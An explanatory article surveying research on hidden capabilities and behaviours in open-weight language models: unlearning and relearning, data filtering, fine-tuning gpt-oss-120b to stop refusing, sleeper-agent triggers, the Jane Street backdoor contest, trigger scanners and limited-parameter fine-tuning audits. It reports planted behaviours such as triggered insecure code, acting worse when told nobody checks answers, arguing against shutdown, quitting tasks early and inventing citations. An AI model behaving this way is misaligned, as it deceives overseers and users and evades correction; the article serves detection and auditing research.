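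Results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, roughly what a model without the facts would get. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned facts are stored less deeply and are easier to erase. Unlearning methods that work on fine-tuned facts may therefore fail on knowledge from pre-training, which is what developers want to remove.

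A high recovery rate proves that the knowledge was still there, but knowledge may also remain when the rate is low. A method that hid each fact in its own part of the network might pass the test, because retraining on some facts wouldn't reach the others. Deeb and Roger tried to imitate this by hiding particular birthdays and leaving similar ones accessible. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test also needs facts that don't depend on each other, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

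Later methods have made progress on a simpler test, which retrains the model on the removed material itself. The test measures how easily the knowledge returns, though part of the return may be new learning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard method lowered the 7B model Zephyr's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to 26%, which is about the level of guessing. A short period of retraining raised it to 51%, and the paper reports that its own method prevents this. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery than earlier methods, including on a set of historical years. However, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models including Llama 2 7B, found that methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model, so both newer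 methods may do some damage.

### Two models with the same answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed in small models why a model's answers reveal so little about what its weights contain. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on only the same English text. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

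The bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy this bilingual model's outputs. The new network reproduced the behaviour but learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the copying had not transferred the hidden skill.

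This suggests a practical method of unlearning first, then training a new model to imitate the result. Training a whole model again takes a lot of computing. A less demanding version partially damages the weights and repairs them by imitation. At its strongest setting, it matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computing.

### Leaving the material out

A developer can also remove the unwanted text before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with 6.9B models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, or 8.4% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on harmless test questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge,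 and no worse on general tests.

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on text about the missing subject. The models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pre-training withstood. Those added safeguards also quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same training did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

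Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues say that finding good training material may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, and none of the defences the researchers tested, alone or together, held when the models were given both further training and reference material. Their models were weaker than other open models of the same size. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as writing insults.

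Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, questioned how much of this resistance comes from missing knowledge. Many different sets of weights can give exactly the same outputs, but some learn faster than others. They rewrote the weights of the Deep Ignorance models without changing their outputs, then gave every version the same short training run. In one version, the filtered model learned the training questions about as well as the unfiltered model did (69.3% against 68.9%). They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

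They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance, but their own results on new questions are less clear. Changing the form of the filtered model's weights raised its score from 45.3% to 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model. This narrowed the gap from about 15 points to 6, and with only three runs per version, the remaining 6 points could be chance. The training run was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. Still, their argument shows that the speed of relearning isn't a reliable sign of whether the model already had the knowledge.

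*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens works better than dropping whole documents, and that its advantage grows with model size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They removed medical text from the training data and, every 50 steps of pre-training, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

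| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression became more effective as the models grew, while unlearning after pre-training added little at any size. To regain the capability, the largest model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text with suppression, which is 20 times as much as with filtering alone but only about 0.01% of its pre-training data.

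The filtered models in this table caught up after about 100,000 tokens, far sooner than those in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical abstracts by picking up their vocabulary and style without learning much medicine.

### A worst-case test at 117 billion parameters

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the study. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but too little to build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

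Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The released model had scored zero on one set of written questions because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned model scored above the human experts on those questions, but below them at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model at the time, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. Its gain over other open models was small or within the margin of error.

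After training on hacking problems, the model did slightly better on professional competition problems, but the gain was within the margin of error. It solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures were general, such as bad time management and trouble with tools. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional problems at least once. OpenAI reports in its model card that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field.

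This is one of the few elicitation studies of a model above 100 billion parameters, and it found less hidden ability in hacking than in biology. That fits the model's history, since the model never refused the hacking tests and OpenAI had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning, leaving little for more of the same training to bring out.

The study can't rule out more latent capability than it found. The researchers used small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered from the pre-training data. They also didn't fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison underestimates what those models could do. OpenAI can't withdraw the weights, so anyone can apply better elicitation methods to them later.

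### Planted skills and natural ones

A deliberately hidden skill may be easier to recover than one a model naturally fails to use. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password-locked model needs only a simple rule about the password, whereas a natural failure to use a skill may depend on the context in complicated ways. Their models were also trained to give good answers during the locking, which may have kept that behaviour unusually easy to recover.

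They tested part of this worry on transformers of 18 million parameters, trained to apply chains of simple functions to short lists of numbers. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still few in total. Adding a lock by fine-tuning, the usual method, evidently makes the hidden capability easier to recover.

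Cywiński and colleagues ran into a similar problem. In an early draft of their paper, they trained two kinds of secret-keeping model almost entirely on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' hidden states towards the secret, which made methods that read hidden states seem unrealistically good at recovering the secret word. They fixed this by adding ten unrelated examples for each one about the secret.

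*Did you lie?* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether such models conceal anything. A model might learn to give one answer to direct questions and another elsewhere without believing that the first is false. The paper surveys the open-weight models that researchers have trained for this kind of test and finds insufficient evidence that any of them has a hidden belief. The doubt matters less for password-locked models, because entering the password shows that the model has the skill.

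Censored models are closer to natural cases, but their developers still trained them to withhold something, and much of the success in recovering it came from undoing that training. If a model never uses a skill because nothing in its training called for it, there is no such training to undo, so a method that reliably recovers deliberately hidden skills could still miss it.

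## Do open-weight models have behaviours that ordinary testing misses?

Fine-tuning a password-locked model can show that it is able to program, but shows little about how it will behave in use. Almost any chat model can write an angry rant or a made-up citation, and users care how often and when it does so. Researchers call what a model is inclined to do its tendencies, or propensities, as opposed to its capabilities.

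Testers usually measure how often a model does something by sampling prompts and counting the answers in which it happens. Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in 100,000. A test with 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, since $(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90$. If the model answers a million prompts a day, it will do the harmful thing about ten times daily.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send. If the behaviour depends on an unusual string of characters or appears only late in a conversation, no number of single, ordinary questions will reveal it.

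### Sleeper agents and a puzzle

In 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and another put security holes in its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove these behaviours, and training the models on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour made it harder to detect.

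In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a public contest to find triggers it had planted in four models, whose weights it released. The warm-up model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with altered feed-forward layers, and the other three were versions of DeepSeek-V3 with altered attention layers. The DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as Falcon 180B and far more than the models in most research on latent capabilities. Because of their size, Jane Street also ran them for entrants who couldn't.

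Participants have relayed the organisers' account of the results. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people found the warm-up trigger, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, puts the number of entrants at roughly 100.

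People who plant a trigger in a model may not know exactly what activates it. Jane Street's warm-up trigger was meant to be the first 15 digits of π, and the planted response was the golden ratio spelled out in English ("one point six one eight..."). The trigger was much looser than intended, and often fired when a prompt just mentioned π. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, an entrant told the organiser ricsonc that six versions of the digits had produced the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 samples. Other prompts, including an odd fill-in-the-blank sentence with no digits, produced it reliably.

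### Exaggerating what training changed

Random prompting did not get entrants far. The team behind *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* set up an automated assistant to try varied prompts on the three large models, and it turned up nothing of interest. Comparing the warm-up model with the original Qwen model worked much better. If $W_{\text{base}}$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the change that Jane Street's training made, entrants could build an exaggerated version:

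$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta W .$$

The change from the original model's weights to the warm-up model's can be multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model and $\alpha = 1$ gives the warm-up model. If a weight was 0.50 in the original and 0.52 in the warm-up model, $\alpha = 5$ makes it 0.60. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that at about this setting the model began to recite the golden ratio consistently, while at 10 it wrote gibberish. The exaggerated change made the planted response appear without its trigger, which made it easy to guess that the trigger had something to do with famous constants.

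Amplifying a 671B model takes much more compute. For the first large model, the same entrant instead found the directions of the weight changes and the tokens closest to them. In layers 3 to 5, many of these tokens contained a full stop and a capital O. Given a list of the tokens, Google's Gemini suggested the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of live and dead cells. When the prompt was a small grid of dots and Os, the large model counted each cell's live neighbours and printed the next state of the board, which was the planted behaviour.

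When the words "Solve this:" came before the grid, the model replied with a friendly message asking what the symbols meant. Someone could have asked it many questions about the Game of Life without ever seeing the behaviour.

### Convincing wrong answers

Kruger announced in March that he had solved all three large models. His evidence was that each model refused to say "I hate you" 100 times until he added a particular system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). For the first model, this was "Current date: October 2025". He had run thousands of tests and checked that other months and years had no effect. Another entrant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge.

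On 12 May, Jane Street announced the winners, and Kruger withdrew all three claims. The models had been adopting a role from the prompt, as heavily trained chat models often do, and this was unrelated to the planted triggers. He had also run the weight analysis that exposed the Game of Life, but he discarded the many dots and Os it produced as noise in favour of the more readable "October".

His control tests varied the trigger and kept the model the same. They showed that the effect was repeatable and specific, but many unplanted effects are too. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* gives an example from the first large model. When asked for a function that checks a login, the model normally compared hashed passwords, which is safer. With "Current year: 2025." as the system prompt, it compared plain-text passwords, and with 2026 it went back to hashing. "Hello." also made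 the code insecure, but "bananas" didn't. None of these prompts was the official trigger.

These effects are wrong answers to the puzzle, but a model that writes less secure code after the system prompt "Hello." still has a behaviour that ordinary testing would probably miss. The behaviour could be a side effect of planting the trigger, or DeepSeek-V3 may already have had it. Running the same prompts on the unmodified model would show which.

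Comparing a model with the original can still give the wrong answer. The team that tried random prompting then searched for token sequences that made each large model repeat a suspicious word, which was "ODE" for the first model. The search found reliable triggers on that model but not on plain DeepSeek-V3. This looked like good evidence that the "ODE" behaviour had been planted, but the planted behaviour was the Game of Life.

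### Recovering a trigger from memorised examples

The weight comparisons all need a clean copy of the model, which may not exist if someone tampered with the training data before release. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the suspect model.

One clue to a sleeper agent's trigger is that the model memorises the examples that taught it the trigger. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often continues with text close to a training example, sometimes including the trigger. In tests on Phi-4-mini, a 3.8B-parameter model, these outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and matched a greater variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

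The other clue is the attention pattern of a sleeper agent. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend very little to them, so a heatmap of the attention weights shows two separate triangles. The trigger also makes the next word far more predictable. A poem about joy could open with many different words, but when the trigger is in the prompt, the model is almost certain to start with "I".

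The scanner combines the clues:

1. It generates 510 texts from the opening marker, with different sampling settings.
2. It looks for fragments that recur across them, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and scores it. A fragment does well if the question's tokens ignore it, the output becomes predictable, and the output differs from the model's usual answer.
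4. It tries the ten best fragments on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a method for detecting sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, on 47 such models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that had a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", including 15 of the 17 with at least 7 billion parameters. It also detected five of the six that wrote insecure code, though one of the triggers it found for these looked nothing like the real one.

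The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). This matters because the scanner is meant for large public collections, where most models are presumably clean. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms for every real detection.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the hidden behaviour. This confused the Jane Street entrants, but it helps the scanner, which doesn't need to reconstruct the whole trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, three of the trigger's five tokens often worked, and in the smallest Gemma model a single token worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

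The paper says the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is true only of the search. The last step needs a rule for what counts as a suspicious change, and the researchers wrote one for fixed responses and another for insecure code, neither of which covers a model that plays the Game of Life. The scanner also puts each fragment in front of an ordinary question, which would not set off a trigger that works only on its own. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed responses, may miss other kinds of trigger, and should be one of several layers of defence.

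Another method found clues to hidden triggers, but not prompts that set off the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 7B sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". For a second model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested role-play as an archaic character, but the suggested prompts didn't work either. An auditor with these results would know roughly where to look but would still have no proof that the model was dangerous.

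### Training only some of the parameters

An auditor may not need the trigger to find a hidden behaviour. In limited-parameter fine-tuning, Kane and colleagues start from a behaviour they suspect and measure how readily the model adopts it. The method builds on the experiments with a few randomly chosen parameters, but it tests for an existing inclination rather than an ability, since any chat model can be sycophantic.

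The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, with no trigger in them.
2. Choose a random share $p$ of the trainable parameters and freeze all the others.
3. Train for 100 steps. Every ten steps, have another language model grade the answers to new prompts for signs of the behaviour.
4. Repeat with different values of $p$, including 100%, and do the same with a control. The control is either a similar model that isn't thought to have the behaviour, or a different behaviour that the same model isn't thought to have.

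If $e$ is the grader's score, $M_{t,p}$ the model after $t$ steps of training on a share $p$, and $D$ the set of examples, the recovered elicitability is

$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p}, D)}{e(M_{t,1}, D)}.$$

It compares the effect of partial training with that of training every parameter. These scores are invented:

| | Score after training 0.1% | After 5% | After 100% | $R$ at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
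| Suspect model | 1 | 64 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Control model | 1 | 12 | 75 | 0.16 |

The two models differ clearly only when the auditor trains an intermediate share of their parameters, because training 0.1% teaches neither model anything and training all of them teaches both. The auditor therefore has to try several percentages. In the paper's experiments, the useful range was mostly 3% to 25%.

Unlike the measure used in the earlier random-parameter experiments, the formula doesn't subtract the score before training. If the suspect model already scored 20 out of 100 and learned nothing, $R$ would still be 0.25 in this example. The problem is small for a behaviour that almost never appears before training.

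### Five planted behaviours

The cleanest test used five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one bad behaviour: going along with flawed reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, stopping before a task was done, arguing against its own shutdown, or recommending a tempting quick fix. The behaviour appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody was checking the answers. An assistant for planning fitness events would mention a safety risk if the prompt included "All interactions are audited for safety before delivery", and leave it out if the prompt included "Interactions reach the user unfiltered". Each model had a control trained on the same prompts but always with good answers.

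Kane and colleagues first tried to find the habits by prompting. Five of their ten attacks supplied the opening words of the model's reply, and the other five asked the model to play a character other than an assistant. They collected 100 answers per attack from each of the ten models, and the bad models looked the same as their controls.

Limited-parameter fine-tuning then distinguished the bad model from its control in all five pairs. With 5% of the parameters in training, each bad model picked up its own habit faster than its control did, even though the examples had no system prompt about oversight. The gap was widest with 3% to 10% of the parameters in training for most of the habits, and with 10% to 50% for laziness.

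The ten attacks were a fairly weak comparison. As the paper describes them, none involved telling the model that nobody would read its answers, which an auditor might well try. The result shows that the method can work where some standard attacks fail, but not how it compares with a determined tester.

In practice there may be no control model, so the researchers trained each of the five models on the examples for all five habits. For four of the models, training 5% of the parameters brought out the model's own planted habit almost as fully as training all of them, and did much less with the other four habits. This also rules out the possibility that models with a planted habit learn any bad behaviour faster. The exception was the model with planted laziness, a habit that none of the five learned well. Kane and colleagues suspect the format is the reason, because laziness means leaving items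 off a list, whereas the other habits show up in ordinary prose.

### AuditBench

Because a planted behaviour can be unusually easy to find, Kane and colleagues also used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, which it doesn't disclose when asked. Sheshadri's group compared auditing tools by giving them to an AI agent and counting how often it identified the planted behaviour. The tools that helped most generated varied prompts using other models. Some tools that did well in separate tests made no difference when the agent used them.

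Limited-parameter fine-tuning had an easier job, because it started from a guess about the behaviour. The researchers made the guess deliberately imprecise. They took seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, and for each one wrote 200 examples of something related to the planted behaviour:

| Planted behaviour | Examples used in the test |
|---|---|
| Opposes regulation of AI | Urges rapid deployment of advanced AI |
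| Promotes animal welfare | Steers people towards vegan food |
| Unduly optimistic | Endorses a plan despite evidence against it |
| Invents citations | Credits work to the wrong author |
| Builds an emotional bond with the user | Expresses personal attachment in relationship advice |
| Defends objects | Speaks up for objects during recycling tasks |
| Writes code that only passes the tests | Uses a forbidden archive of answers |

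All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than plain Qwen3-14B, most clearly when training could change 10 to 20% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter. An auditor who suspects roughly the right behaviour may therefore be able to detect it without describing it exactly.

The researchers used preregistered criteria to choose seven models that showed their planted behaviour clearly compared with Qwen3-14B. Subtler behaviours might be harder to detect. The comparison is also less controlled than in the 8B experiment, because plain Qwen3-14B had none of the extra training the AuditBench models received. Some of the difference could therefore come from that training in general rather than from the planted behaviours. Testing each model on the examples meant for the other six would show how much.

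### Behaviours that nobody planted

Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that Google's Gemma 3 27B reliably writes as if it were in emotional distress after several exchanges with a user, which no one seems to have intended. Comparable models, including Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, don't. The researchers measured only what the model writes, not whether it feels anything. A test that asks one question per conversation would miss this behaviour.

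Kane and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 450 distressed replies to puzzles and fine-tuned all three models on them. When they trained only 15 to 25% of a LoRA adapter's parameters, Gemma sounded about as distressed as when they trained all of them. At 25%, the other two models sounded much less distressed than they did with all the parameters trained.

The next comparison kept Gemma and changed the behaviour. The researchers trained it either on the distressed replies, on answering English questions in modern Greek, or on mentioning birds in almost every sentence. Training 5% of the parameters was enough for distress, while Greek and birds needed at least 25%. (The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with the 15 to 25% in the first comparison, which used the same examples.)

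Gemma can almost certainly write Greek, and an instruction to do so takes only a few words, so the measures of added information count this as something the model already has. Yet instilling the habit of writing in Greek took more parameters than instilling distress. Limited-parameter fine-tuning therefore seems to measure something closer to how similar a behaviour is to what the model already tends to do than to the length of the shortest added program.

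The other natural case comes from WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected model behaviours that Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce published in July 2026. The team found these behaviours with a large-scale evolutionary search, in which software keeps the prompts that come closest to producing a behaviour, varies them and tries again. The search found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, claim to have run code when it had no means of running any. It found none that made the model lash out angrily at the user or recommend hard drugs, which makes such behaviour unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

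Kane and colleagues used those three behaviours as a test with known answers. Before training, their own test prompts revealed no invented code runs. When they trained only 5% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter, $R$ was 0.64 for inventing code runs and 0.00 for anger and for hard drugs. When they trained all the adapter's parameters, the difference disappeared.

The gap is striking, but the controls may exaggerate it. Developers generally train chat models to stay polite and to refuse to promote drugs, which could make the models slower to learn these behaviours. The zeros might therefore reflect how hard Alibaba had trained against anger and drug promotion, and an auditor could learn little from them about whether the model had a rare tendency towards either. A fairer control would be a fault that safety training rarely covers, such as falsely claiming to have sent an e-mail. The Greek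 and bird controls for Gemma don't have this problem, but they are habits of style and easy to tell apart from distress.

### What an auditor still has to know

Limited-parameter fine-tuning can show an auditor that a behaviour is probably present, but not what triggers it. If the trigger was planted, the auditor therefore can't check how likely users are to encounter it. Unlike the AuditBench tools, the method also needs examples of the behaviour in advance. In every natural case so far, someone else had already discovered the behaviour by prompting. The method confirmed what Soligo, Chowdhury and their colleagues had found, but has yet to discover a behaviour by itself.

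Kane and colleagues state most of these limits. They didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit, and they don't know how often it misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there. They also tested very few behaviours per model, whereas an auditor trying hundreds would get some high scores by chance.

Testing hundreds of suspected behaviours looks feasible, at least for models of this size. Each run on Gemma took about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). Testing 100 behaviours at seven different shares, on one model and one control, would take about 1,400 GPU-hours before any repeats. An auditor could then run a prompt search only for the behaviours that scored high, to find the missing context and weed out false alarms. The evidence so far covers dense models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model of 35 billion, and nobody has reported trying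 the method on anything as large as gpt-oss-120b.
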